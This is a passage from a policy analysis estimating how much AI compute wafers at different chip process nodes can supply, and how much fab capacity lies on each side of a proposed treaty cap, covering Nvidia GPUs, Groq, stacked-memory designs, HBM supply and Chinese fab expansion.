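Nvidia changed its designs and its processes at the same time, so the table of wafer outputs combines the two effects. The P100, made on 16nm, and the V100, made on 12nm, come close to separating them because the two processes are similar. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that the same circuit takes only 16% more area on 16nm than on 12nm, and it uses the same wafer price for both. Yet the V100 is six times as fast as the P100 at the same rated power, on a die one-third larger.

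Most of that gain came from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction and don't require a new node. Dally reports that on a 45nm process, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data uses about 30 picojoules, twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by the 16-bit multiplication and addition that a basic instruction performs. A tensor-core instruction uses the same 30 picojoules for fetching and decoding but 110 for arithmetic. Google's TPUs save energy in a similar way, also without needing a new node, by passing each number through a large grid of multipliers. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, says that the grid reuses fetched data more than a hundred times and cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold.

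Dividing peak speed by the number of transistors is a rough way to separate the effect of the node from that of the design in the later chips. The K20X performs about 550 operations per second for each transistor and the P100 about 1,400. The V100, A40 and A100 all perform between 5,300 and 5,900, and the H100 reaches 12,400. From the V100 to the A100, peak speed rose 2.5-fold and the number of transistors rose 2.6-fold, so nearly all of the gain came from the node.

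The H100 has only 1.5 times as many transistors as the A100 but is 3.2 times as fast. 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* reports that a 5nm circuit can run about 15% faster than a 7nm one at the same power. Together, the extra transistors and faster circuits account for a factor of about 1.7. The rest came from a better design and a power limit of 700 watts instead of 400. If Nvidia had built something like the H100 on 7nm, a wafer at 70% yield might have supplied about 25 H100-equivalents, compared with 14 for the A100. This rough estimate suggests that the A100 understates how much compute per wafer a line at 5nm would leave uncapped.

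Intel's Gaudi line of AI chips, which moved from 16nm to 7nm and then 5nm, is a poor test of the node for the same reason. Intel rates the 7nm Gaudi 2 at 432 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 watts, and launched the 5nm Gaudi 3 at about 1,800 trillion and 900 watts. But Gaudi 3 joins two processor dies in one package, so each die is about twice as fast as Gaudi 2's. Energy per operation fell by nearly two-thirds, whereas moving from 7nm to 5nm normally saves about 30% at the same speed.

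*Defying Moore* gives estimates for the same circuit on successive processes. The last two columns apply its power estimates to the V100 and compare the results with the chips Nvidia sold.

| Process | Area (12nm = 1) | Power (12nm = 1) | V100 energy per operation, scaled (pJ) | Actual chip (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.4 | 2.4 (V100) |
| 7nm | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 1.3 (A100) |
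| 5nm | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.71 (H100) |
| 3nm | 0.14 | 0.43 | 1.0 | – |

On these estimates, the node accounts for a 2.3-fold saving in energy between the V100 and the H100, out of a total of 3.4. Its share of the gains since 28nm is smaller, because those also include the arrival of tensor cores and short number formats. Dally attributes the 5,000-fold rise in single-chip speed from the K20X to the B200 of 2024 to five causes: shorter number formats (a factor of 16 to 32), complex instructions (12.5), skipping zeros (2), larger dies (2), and the process improvement from 28nm to 4nm (only 2.5 to 3). These causes overlap, since a denser process also made room for the extra multipliers. Dally is chief scientist at Nvidia, which sells designs and buys its wafers, and this may bias how he divides the credit. But the other four factors multiply to at least 800, and bias could not explain so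 large a gap between them and the process.

Peak speeds also overstate the gap in real applications. *Defying Moore* reports tests of the V100 and A100 on six standard AI applications, where the A100 was between 1.2 and 2.2 times as fast, compared with 2.5 times by peak speed. On BERT, an early language model and the closest of the six to current ones, it was 2.1 times as fast. This is probably because the A100 reads its memory only 1.7 times as fast as the V100, so any step that waits for data speeds up by only about that much. The article also models the effect of the node alone, holding memory speed and die area fixed. In that model, a chip running language models is 2.0 times as fast at 7nm as at 12nm, and 2.6 times as fast at 5nm as at 12nm.

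Older chips have more memory bandwidth for each operation. Eight V100s roughly match one H100 in peak speed, but together they can read 7.2 terabytes per second from memory, compared with about 3.3 for the H100. But they also need eight packages, each with its own stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI describes as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. They also have to exchange results over a network, which an H100 does internally. The net effect depends on the workload, and for training a very large model, the need to communicate over a network could well cancel much of the benefit of the extra bandwidth.

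### The claim that older chips cost ten times as much

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, argued in its influential report *AI Chips* that old nodes are close to useless for advanced AI. CSET wrote that the energy bills of older AI chips "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels" and put the resulting costs and slowdowns at a factor of ten or more. If that were true of every uncapped node, a drafter could set the line at 5nm and ignore the older nodes.

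CSET says in a companion brief that state-of-the-art chips are at least ten times as cost-effective as older ones over three years. A footnote defines "state-of-the-art" as 16nm or finer, which includes all the FinFET generations from 16nm to 5nm. The claim therefore compares those generations with 20nm, 28nm and older processes, and it doesn't show that a 7nm or 12nm chip is uneconomic beside a 5nm one.

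Going by CSET's price estimates, the silicon for a given amount of AI compute costs less than twice as much on an older node as on 5nm. CSET put the 2020 price of a TSMC wafer at $3,984 on 16/12nm, $9,346 on 7nm and $16,988 on 5nm. For a chip with about 90 billion transistors, it calculated prices of $331, $233 and $238 on the same nodes. TSMC has never confirmed these figures. Dividing the wafer prices by the wafer outputs at 70% yield gives about $730 per H100-equivalent on 12nm, $680 on 7nm and $390 on 5nm. All three are under 3% of the $26,000 to $30,000 that Epoch AI estimates buyers paid for an H100.

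Energy is also a smaller share of the cost than CSET's argument implies. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) broke down the cost of hardware and energy for training leading models, spreading the price of the hardware over its useful life. On average, AI chips made up 44%, the rest of the server 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. These shares reflect Nvidia's high prices. A government making its own chips at cost would pay less for hardware, so energy would be a larger share.

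Matching an H100 takes 7.9 V100s and 3.4 times the energy. If each V100, including its part of the server and network, costs no more than an H100 including the same, the total must be between 3.4 and 7.9 times the cost of the H100, whatever energy's share of that cost. With energy at 9%, it is about 7.5 times. The same calculation for the A100 gives about 3 times. The real figures should be lower because older chips are cheaper, unless the cost of connecting them rises faster than their number. Replacing each H100 with K20Xs would take 250 chips, and the energy alone would cost more than seven times as much as the whole H100 system. CSET's reasoning therefore works for the 28nm GPUs of 2012 but fails for 12nm and 7nm.

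Market prices imply an even smaller gap between 7nm and 5nm. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2023, when companies were buying both chips, a dollar spent on 7nm A100s bought about 80% as much performance as a dollar spent on 5nm-class H100s. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, although both use 5nm-class processes. Epoch's measure includes gains from shorter number formats, so only models that can use those formats get the full improvement.

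Developers' behaviour fits these prices better than it fits a tenfold penalty. For leading AI chips from the V100 onwards, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. This is only indirect evidence, because companies will keep using chips they already own after they would have stopped buying more of them. But if electricity had made older chips too expensive to run, companies would have switched them off much sooner.

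## Checking how far chip design can make up for an older node

Nvidia made one generation of its large AI chips on 12nm and then moved to 7nm. Under a cap with a line at 7nm, designers outside the cap would have to use older processes for as long as the cap lasted, and they would put far more effort into designing chips for them. Past chips could therefore understate the computing power that an uncapped wafer might eventually supply. *Defying Moore*, the source of the process scaling estimates above, tries to measure by how much. It first calculates how much a newer node improves an unchanged design, then simulates what a better design could do on 12nm.

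### What a newer node adds to the same design

The calculation divides an AI program's running time into three parts. Compute-heavy operations, such as large matrix multiplications, run as fast as the chip can do arithmetic. Bandwidth-heavy operations wait for data from memory. Latency-heavy operations are small or irregular steps that keep neither the arithmetic circuits nor the memory busy. The gain from a new chip is then

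speedup = 1 ÷ (r_bw ÷ s_bw + r_c ÷ s_c + r_l ÷ s_l)

Each r is the share of the old chip's running time spent on bandwidth-heavy (bw), compute-heavy (c) or latency-heavy (l) operations, and the three shares add up to 1. Each s is how many times faster the new chip runs that kind of operation.

*Defying Moore* sets s_bw at 1 because 16nm and 3nm chips can both use HBM. For s_c, it keeps the die size the same and multiplies the gain in density by the gain in circuit speed. For s_l, it raises the density gain to a power between 0.25 and 1, since extra circuits help only a little with small steps. The table shows its scaling estimates and its results for language models. The compute gains at 7nm and 5nm are calculated from the area and delay columns, while the 14.5 at 3nm comes directly from the article.

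| Process | Cost per transistor (12nm = 1) | Area (12nm = 1) | Delay (12nm = 1) | Compute gain (s_c) | Speedup on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.25 | – | – |
| 12nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 7nm | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 5nm | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| 3nm | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 14.5 | 2.9 |

For language models, the article assumes that 64% of the running time is compute-heavy and up to 10% is latency-heavy, which leaves 26% for memory. At 3nm, arithmetic runs 14.5 times as fast and the latency-heavy steps run 2.6 times as fast, so the formula gives a speedup for the whole program of 1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6), or 2.9. The overall gain is much smaller than the gain in arithmetic because the wait for memory doesn't shrink. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would give a speedup of no more than 3.8. For a line at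 5nm, the relevant comparison is with 7nm, and the article puts the advantage of 3nm over 7nm at only 1.45.

The formula is fairly accurate. Using the V100's running-time shares and the two chips' published speeds, it predicts that the A100 will run BERT 2.3 times as fast as the V100, slightly above the measured 2.1. It does worst on a recommendation model, where it predicts a speedup of 1.8 times and the measured speedup is 1.2. But this check used the A100's faster memory, so it doesn't test the assumption that memory speed stays the same.

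### Where the 2.9 comes from

The article seems to overstate the advantage of 3nm. It says that it holds clock frequency constant, but its figure of 14.5 includes a 2.2-fold rise in frequency. With frequency held constant, the advantage of 3nm falls from 2.9 to 2.5. Heat would reduce it further. By the article's own estimates, a 3nm die of the same size would hold 6.7 times as many circuits, each using 43% of the power, so it would draw nearly three times the power even at the old frequency.

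The 64% is also slightly off. It comes from a hypothetical 3nm chip twice as fast as the H100, but the formula needs shares from the older chip. In the article's measurements on the 12nm V100, BERT was 72% compute-heavy, 25% bandwidth-heavy and 3% latency-heavy. Using those shares raises the advantage of 3nm to 3.2.

The type of work makes a much bigger difference. The first row below is the article's result, and the other rows use the same formula with different values.

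| Running time on the 12nm chip | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article's language-model case | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| The same, with no rise in frequency | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| BERT, as measured on the V100 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| The article's case, with memory 3.7 times as fast on every chip | 2.5 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 90% compute-heavy, 10% bandwidth-heavy | 2.7 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 20% compute-heavy, 80% bandwidth-heavy | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

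In the fourth row, every chip has memory as fast as the H100's, which is 3.7 times as fast as the V100's. With such memory, a 12nm chip spends less time waiting for data and more time on arithmetic, where the newer node helps most. Faster memory therefore helps both the 12nm chip and the newer-node chip but widens the gap between them.

Developers who train large models arrange the work to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, so the 90% row is probably closer to training than the article's case is. Generating text for one user at a time is near the other extreme. *Sangam* (2025), a proposal for putting computation inside memory, cites findings that GPUs often run below 20% utilisation in such work. Utilisation isn't the same as a share of running time, but such low utilisation suggests that a 12nm chip with good memory would lose very little on this kind of work.

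A drafter could reasonably use 2.9 for a mixed workload on 2017 memory, but 5 or 6 seems safer for training on current memory. With a line at 7nm, uncapped chips would then be much better suited to running models than to training them. With a line at 5nm, the gap stays modest even in the 90% case, where a 3nm chip is 2.3 times as fast as a 7nm one.

### Simulated 12nm chips against the A100 and H100

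*Defying Moore* then examines Galileo, a purpose-built design for 12nm made up of a grid of small tiles. Each tile has a simple processor core, a wide arithmetic unit and a slice of the chip's cache. The caches send data to the tiles that will need it without waiting for a request, and one transmission can serve many tiles. Galileo also leaves out much of what makes a GPU flexible, such as its very large register files and its hardware for managing thousands of threads. The article estimates that this kind of specialisation halves the memory bandwidth a chip needs and reduces its area by a factor of 1.7.

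It simulates two versions: G7, which it sizes to match the A100, and G5, which it aims at the H100.

| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12nm | 7nm | 12nm | 5nm class |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Clock frequency (GHz) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
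| Memory (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| HBM stacks | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Speed on inference (Nvidia chip = 1) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Speed on training (Nvidia chip = 1) | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

The speeds are averages over the six applications of MLPerf, a standard benchmark. G7 also does six to seven times as much work per unit of energy as the A100, and G5 does three to four times as much as the H100. If these figures are right, a 12nm fab could compete with TSMC's 5nm process, and drawing the cap's line at 7nm would achieve little.

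The result against the H100 is the weaker of the two. A G5 with the H100's peak rate would need a die larger than lithography machines can print in one exposure, so G5's peak rate is 22% lower. G5 performs worse than the H100 at training BERT, the only language model among the six applications. The article attributes this to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit numbers, which a 12nm chip could copy. That is plausible, but the simulation doesn't include it. The comparison also uses a slower, 350-watt version of the H100. The 700-watt version has a 31% higher peak rate, which could erase G5's 10% lead in training.

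The results also call for caution because G7 and G5 exist only as simulations. They run at 2.4GHz, while the V100 reached about 1.5GHz on the same node. At the V100's frequency, G7's peak rate would be about 207 trillion operations per second instead of 324. Memory is another weakness. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140GB in 16-bit form, which would fill two H100s or five G5s, and training needs several times as much. The tests ran on single chips, so they leave out the overhead of connecting several. The article treats this overhead as a separate problem for any chip, but it is greater for designs that need more chips.

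According to the article, a new chip takes about 18 months to develop, and software is a significant hurdle for any design that competes with GPUs. For the first year or two of a cap, uncapped fabs could therefore probably make only designs like the V100. After that, the V100 would become a less and less reliable guide to what those fabs could make.

### Why specialised chips often use old nodes

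A designer of specialised chips may not want the newest available node. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) studied the cost of custom chips for data centres that run one kind of work. It counted both running costs and the one-off costs of labour, design software, licensed circuit blocks and masks. A set of masks cost $2.25 million at 28nm and $5.7 million at 16nm. The total one-off cost of a deep-learning chip was $4.3 million at 28nm and $8.6 million at 16nm.

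Newer nodes pay off only when the volume of work is large enough to recover these costs. Across the four applications studied, 16nm became the cheapest choice only once the work would have cost about $6.4 billion on ordinary servers. For deep learning, even 40nm was the cheapest choice for work that would have cost up to $326 million on those servers.

These thresholds don't help a country that wants to match a leading AI developer, because spending at that scale would justify the newest node it could get. A 16nm mask set costs about as much as 200 H100s. The thresholds matter for a cap mainly because they show who could order a custom AI chip from an uncapped fab. Many companies and all governments can afford a few million dollars, so development costs would not stop them.

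Khazraee and colleagues also give a better idea of 28nm than Nvidia's K20X does, which matters for a line at 16nm. They estimated the performance of deep-learning servers based on a published accelerator design:

| Process | Trillion operations per second per server | Watts per trillion operations per second | Lifetime cost per trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40nm | 118 | 19.6 | $100 |
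| 28nm | 470 | 7.4 | $44 |
| 16nm | 1,176 | 2.7 | $18 |

On the same basis, a server with a K20X cost about $17,600, or 400 times as much as the custom 28nm server. At 70% yield, a wafer of the custom 28nm chips would supply about 1.0 H100-equivalents, compared with 0.28 for K20Xs. Matching xAI's Colossus with the custom chips would take about 190,000 wafers and 1.5 gigawatts before cooling and networking. With K20Xs it would take 720,000 wafers, and the chips alone would draw about 12 gigawatts. These comparisons with the H100 favor the custom design, because its operations are simpler than the floating-point operations in an H100's rating. Still, power alone would not rule out a large AI cluster on 28nm. The greater obstacle is that the custom chips would need about 40 times as many wafers as H100s.

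### Groq's 14nm chip

One specialised chip on an old node is already in use, a 14nm processor that the American start-up Groq designed for running models. Groq (2024) rates it at 188 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 215 watts. It is 50% faster than the V100 and uses less than half the energy per operation, although the V100 is made on a slightly newer process. It uses 1.1 picojoules per operation, less than even the 7nm A100, which uses 1.3. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, part of a US national laboratory, has installed a rack of 72 Groq chips, according to ALCF's *System Overview*.

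The chip's published specifications fell over time. At launch, TechSpot listed 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a maximum frequency of 1.25GHz. Groq's 2024 figures are 750 trillion and 0.9GHz. Figures for chips that have yet to ship, including the simulated G7 and G5, may also prove too high.

With Groq's die area of 725mm², the formula for wafer output gives the following comparison, again at 70% yield.

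| Chip | Process | Status | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khazraee and colleagues' design | 28nm | Modelled | 1.0 |
| V100 | 12nm | Sold | 5.5 |
| Groq | 14nm | Sold | 9.7 |
| G7 or G5 | 12nm | Simulated | 26 |
| A100 | 7nm | Sold | 14 |
| H100 | 5nm class | Sold | 43 |

Real products therefore support a figure of up to about 10 for a 14nm or 12nm wafer. The simulations suggest 26 is possible, but no chip on those nodes has come close.

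Groq's chip achieves its speed by using no external memory. It holds 230MB of SRAM, a fast type of memory made from ordinary transistors on the processor die, and reads it at up to 80 terabytes per second, compared with 3.3 for an H100 reading its HBM. Groq advertises up to ten times the energy efficiency of GPUs. An H100 uses less energy per arithmetic operation, so any such gain would have to come from not having to access external memory.

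The drawback is memory capacity. Holding a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes at least 304 Groq chips, or about six wafers of working dies, but only one H100. All 72 chips at Argonne together hold less than 17GB. The design suits a company that serves one model to many users at high speed, but it is poorly suited to training, which has to store several times as much data for each parameter.

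Nvidia has since licensed Groq's technology, in an agreement cited in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Nvidia now offers a rack of 256 processors based on the successor to Groq's chip, with 128GB of SRAM in total, or half a gigabyte per processor. It pairs this rack with racks of ordinary GPUs, which suggests that SRAM works better as a supplement to large memories than as a replacement for them.

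### Stacking memory on 14nm logic

In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed placing 18nm DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, directly on top of a processor with 14nm logic to get both speed and capacity. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert* translates his claims that the combination would perform comparably to Nvidia's 4nm chips, and that a very large computing centre built from it would use 85% less energy than a conventional one and cost 57% as much.

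Hybrid bonding joins the dies by fusing tiny copper contacts on one die to those on another. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) gives a density of 110,000 connections per square millimetre, with contacts 3 micrometres apart. The shorter path reduces the energy for reading memory to between 0.66 and 0.88 picojoules per bit, 77% to 83% less than HBM. Reading at 6.4 terabytes per second would therefore use about 40 watts instead of 200.

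That is a large saving, but it casts doubt on the claimed 85%. Even if a conventional chip spent all its energy on reading memory, better memory access alone would save at most 83%. Arithmetic also uses more energy on 14nm than on 4nm, which reduces the overall saving. Wei's figure would be plausible only if the chip's architecture saved further energy or the comparison was with an inefficient system.

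When Wei made the proposal, Tom's Hardware called it hypothetical and found no evidence that such a chip existed. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives the proposed chip's claimed speed as 120 trillion operations per second, about the same as a V100. Wei heads Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, according to *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (Cao, 2026). In July 2026 the company announced a product based on the idea, the DF1000, a 14nm chip with stacked memory. *Nvidia's future challenger?* (Chen, 2026) reports the company's specifications: 520 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 6.4 terabytes per second from memory. The company promised to start shipping by the end of 2026.

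On those figures, the DF1000 has a little over half the H100's peak rate and nearly twice its memory speed. By the formula in *Defying Moore*, that would make it strong at generating text and weak at training. Electronics For You similarly describes it as comparable to some Western chips on certain inference tasks but behind current ones in training. All the performance figures come from the company, and they don't show how much compute a 14nm wafer would supply, because a package can contain several dies.

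TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) lists two more chips that the company plans to release, one in late 2026 with twice the performance and another in late 2027 that is meant to compete with Nvidia's B300. But Wei says that stacking often lowers yields and that limited access to advanced nodes still ultimately limits performance. He is credible on this point because he has the most to gain from the opposite view.

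Other Chinese companies are taking the same route. In May 2026, Huawei announced a stacking strategy called the "Tau Scaling Law". In August, a smaller company, Guangyu Xinchen, said it had begun mass deployment of a stacked AI processor for use outside data centres (Hsiao 2026, DIGITIMES). A line at 7nm would leave a 14nm processor such as the DF1000 uncapped, while a line at 16nm would cap it. But researchers have already proposed stacked designs with 28nm and 40nm logic, which none of the three lines would cap.

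### Memory and packaging as limits on output

Of these chips, only Groq's could be made in quantity with uncapped wafers alone. Chips like the A100 and G7 also need HBM, and the DF1000 needs hybrid bonding. A shortage of either could limit production long before the wafers run out.

Memory supply can tightly limit Huawei's chip production. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) forecast that the memory maker CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use about eight stacks each. Without the memory constraint, it expected SMIC to make enough processor dies for more than 5 million chips.

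Even 2 million stacks may have been optimistic. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in November 2026 that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM but didn't name the source, so outsiders can't tell how much more it could get. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that CXMT could start mass-producing a more advanced type in 2027.

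When memory is the scarce input, compute per memory stack matters more than compute per wafer. With 2 million stacks, a country could build 400,000 chips like the A100, with a combined peak rate equal to about 126,000 H100s, or 1 million like the simulated G7, equal to about 327,000. The million G7s would need fewer than 13,000 wafers, so 12nm capacity beyond that would not yield more chips. Total memory would be the same whichever chip used the stacks, and it would limit the size of the models the G7s could train.

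Makers can avoid HBM, but each alternative has a drawback. Groq's approach takes a lot of silicon. The cheaper memory used in graphics cards and phones is widely available, but Patel and colleagues consider it too slow for leading language models. Stacked DRAM looks more promising because CXMT already had capacity for about 250,000 ordinary memory wafers a month in 2025, though bonding would be the bottleneck.

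Bonding also compounds the yield losses that Wei mentioned. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes the DF1000's memory as stacked at wafer level. A maker that bonds whole wafers can't discard the bad dies first. If 80% of the logic dies and 90% of the memory dies work, and 95% of the bonds succeed, about 68% of the stacks will work. A second layer of memory reduces that to 58%. *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China's largest chip-equipment makers are now buying their way into the technology. This constraint may therefore ease within the life of a treaty.

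A memory shortage would protect a cap only if makers had no time to prepare for it. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement of US memory controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. At two stacks per chip, that stock would supply 3.5 million G7 chips, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, all made on an uncapped process.

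## Counting the fabs on each side of the line

Better chip designs and stacked memory raise the compute that an uncapped wafer can supply. The number of uncapped wafers depends on who owns fabs on each side of the line. Ownership also determines whom a cap burdens, and a government is unlikely to agree to one that restricts its own fabs but not a rival's.

A fair starting estimate is that fewer than 20 fabs matter for AI chips today, and fewer still make the processor dies. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of the commentary on MIRI's draft treaty, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic in AI chips, and probably only two or three plants run the 5nm-class process used for most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could halt production outright, because the world has only a handful of relevant fabs, packaging plants,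 HBM makers and EUV suppliers. But these counts describe where companies make AI chips now, while most buyers can still order from TSMC. Under a cap, orders would move to the best uncapped node, so a drafter also has to count the fabs that would receive them.

### World capacity by node class

The table gives approximate capacity at the end of 2026, in 300mm wafer starts per month.

| Node class | Capacity | Main makers |
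|---|---|---|
| 3nm and 2nm | 280,000 at TSMC, plus Samsung and Intel | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| 5nm and 7nm classes together | Up to 700,000 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC |
| 16/14/12nm class | No dependable total | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries, SMIC |
| 28nm and older, foundries only | Very roughly 2.3 million | TSMC, UMC, SMIC, GlobalFoundries, Hua Hong, Nexchip |

The figures in the top row are the firmest. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) cites supply-chain reports that TSMC will reach 180,000 wafers a month at 3nm by the end of the year and nearly 100,000 at 2nm. The 3nm target is still rising; in March, Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026), an analysis for the research firm IDC, put it at 165,000.

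The second row is world capacity at 7nm and finer minus TSMC's 3nm and 2nm lines. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, forecast that world capacity at 7nm and finer would pass 1 million wafers a month in 2026, up from 850,000 in 2024, and reach 1.4 million in 2028, according to SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025). Subtracting the TSMC lines from the 2026 figure leaves about 700,000. Public figures don't split this between 5nm and 7nm, which a drafter choosing between those two cutoffs would need to know. The split is also changing, because TSMC is converting some of its 5nm lines to 3nm.

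SEMI's forecast also implies about 9.7 million wafers a month of 300mm capacity in 2026 for all kinds of chips, including memory. A line at 7nm would therefore cover roughly a tenth of that capacity. The covered portion is growing about twice as fast as the rest of the industry. SEMI expects annual spending on equipment for 2nm and finer to rise from $19 billion in 2024 to $43 billion in 2028.

The figure for 28nm and older, about 2.3 million, is SEMI's 1 million multiplied by 7/3. The ratio comes from the research firm TrendForce, which expected foundries to have about seven wafers of mature capacity for every three of advanced capacity through 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023). The estimate is crude because SEMI's total probably includes Intel, which mostly makes its own chips, and leaves out the 16/14/12nm class.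 The first error would make the estimate too high and the second too low. The figure also excludes companies such as Texas Instruments that make older chips for themselves.

The OECD's *The chip landscape* describes a database of 1,433 fabs built from the leading commercial sources, and warns that those sources' data on process nodes are inconsistent and incomplete. For example, the OECD found that the main commercial database did not match the eleven logic nodes listed on Samsung's website. Coverage of China is the weakest, so Chinese capacity is probably understated. A treaty body could not buy a reliable baseline, so it would have to require declarations of capacity by node before it could set a quota.

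### China's mature-node buildout

China has expanded fastest at 28nm and older nodes, which all three lines leave uncapped. The estimates of its share in the next table cover different things. The IC Insights, 2024 TrendForce and IDC figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). The lower of the two TrendForce forecasts comes from TechPowerUp, and the higher from I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*. The SEMI China figures come from The Financial Express' *AI boom accelerates China's chip industry growth as demand strains supply chain* (2026), and the US Trade Representative's projection comes from Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2024).

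| Estimate | What it covers | China's share | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC Insights | 28nm to 65nm | 18% in 2020, 31.5% in 2023 | – |
| TrendForce, lower forecast | Mature foundry capacity | 29% in 2023 | 33% in 2027 |
| TrendForce, higher forecast | Mature foundry capacity | 31% in 2023 | 39% in 2027 |
| TrendForce, later figure | Mature-node chips produced | 34% in 2024 | – |
| SEMI China | Capacity at 22nm to 40nm | 37% in 2026 | 42% in 2028 |
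| IDC | Mature-node capacity | – | Over 38% in 2030 |
| US Trade Representative | "Foundational" logic capacity | – | About half in 2029 |

The higher TrendForce forecast has held up well. It rises from 31% in 2023 to 39% in 2027, which implies 33% in 2024 and 37% in 2026 if growth is steady. TrendForce later put 2024 at 34%, and SEMI China puts 2026 at 37%, although for a narrower range of nodes. The lower forecast was an underestimate, and China will probably pass IDC's figure for 2030 several years early. The US Trade Representative's projection is the highest, but the office made it when opening a trade case against China's chip industry, and a large number would have helped that case.

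The share is rising partly because other countries are adding little. Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the current expansion in 300mm mature capacity, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026). TSMC plans to cut its own mature capacity over the next one to three years. Taiwanese foundries have raised prices and switched production lines to power chips, many of them for AI servers. Their former customers are moving orders for display drivers and camera sensors to China.

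Several Chinese companies are building at once:

| Company | Project | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nexchip | New fab for 40nm and 28nm | 55,000 |
| Wingsky | Shanghai | 45,000 |
| CanSemi | Guangzhou | 40,000 |
| Hua Hong | Wuxi, $6.7 billion | 30,000 |

The Nexchip figure comes from TrendForce and the others from *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026), an industry list of fab projects. Together the four projects would add 170,000 wafers a month. SMIC is spending more than $8 billion a year and planned to start another fab in Beijing in the second half of 2026.

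Much of this capacity is for nodes older than 28nm. TrendForce reports that demand at Chinese foundries is strongest at 90nm and above, and TechInsights' *Top-Tier 300mm Fabs Ramp Up Wafer Capacity in 2025* (2025) finds that the newer Chinese firms are growing mainly in power, analog and specialty chips. Nexchip finished developing its 28nm process only in March 2026. In *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, Liang and Li project that Chinese foundries will have 31% of the world's 28nm capacity by 2027.

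These wafers would provide much less AI compute than their number suggests. By the earlier estimates, a wafer of custom 28nm AI chips supplies about 1 H100-equivalent and a wafer of 7nm A100s about 14, both at 70% yield. Even if all four projects made only 28nm AI chips, their combined output would equal only about 12,000 7nm wafers a month. The gap left by a 16nm line is therefore smaller than China's 37% share implies, at least as long as those fabs stay on old processes.

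### SMIC's advanced capacity

SMIC's total capacity in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.117 million wafers a month, according to 凤凰网's report on the company's results, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC counts in 200mm equivalents, and a 300mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this is about 496,000 wafers a month in the 300mm units used for other fabs. SMIC added the equivalent of 9,000 wafers a month that quarter.

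Only a small part of SMIC's capacity is at 7nm or finer. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that this part would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they called this estimate conservative. If they are right, these lines make up about 12% of SMIC's capacity and about 6% of the world's capacity at 7nm and finer.

Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gives a much lower figure. Its sources put China's total output of relatively advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. One source mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. *Fab Tracker Q226* also records a target of increasing 7nm and 5nm output fivefold by 2028.

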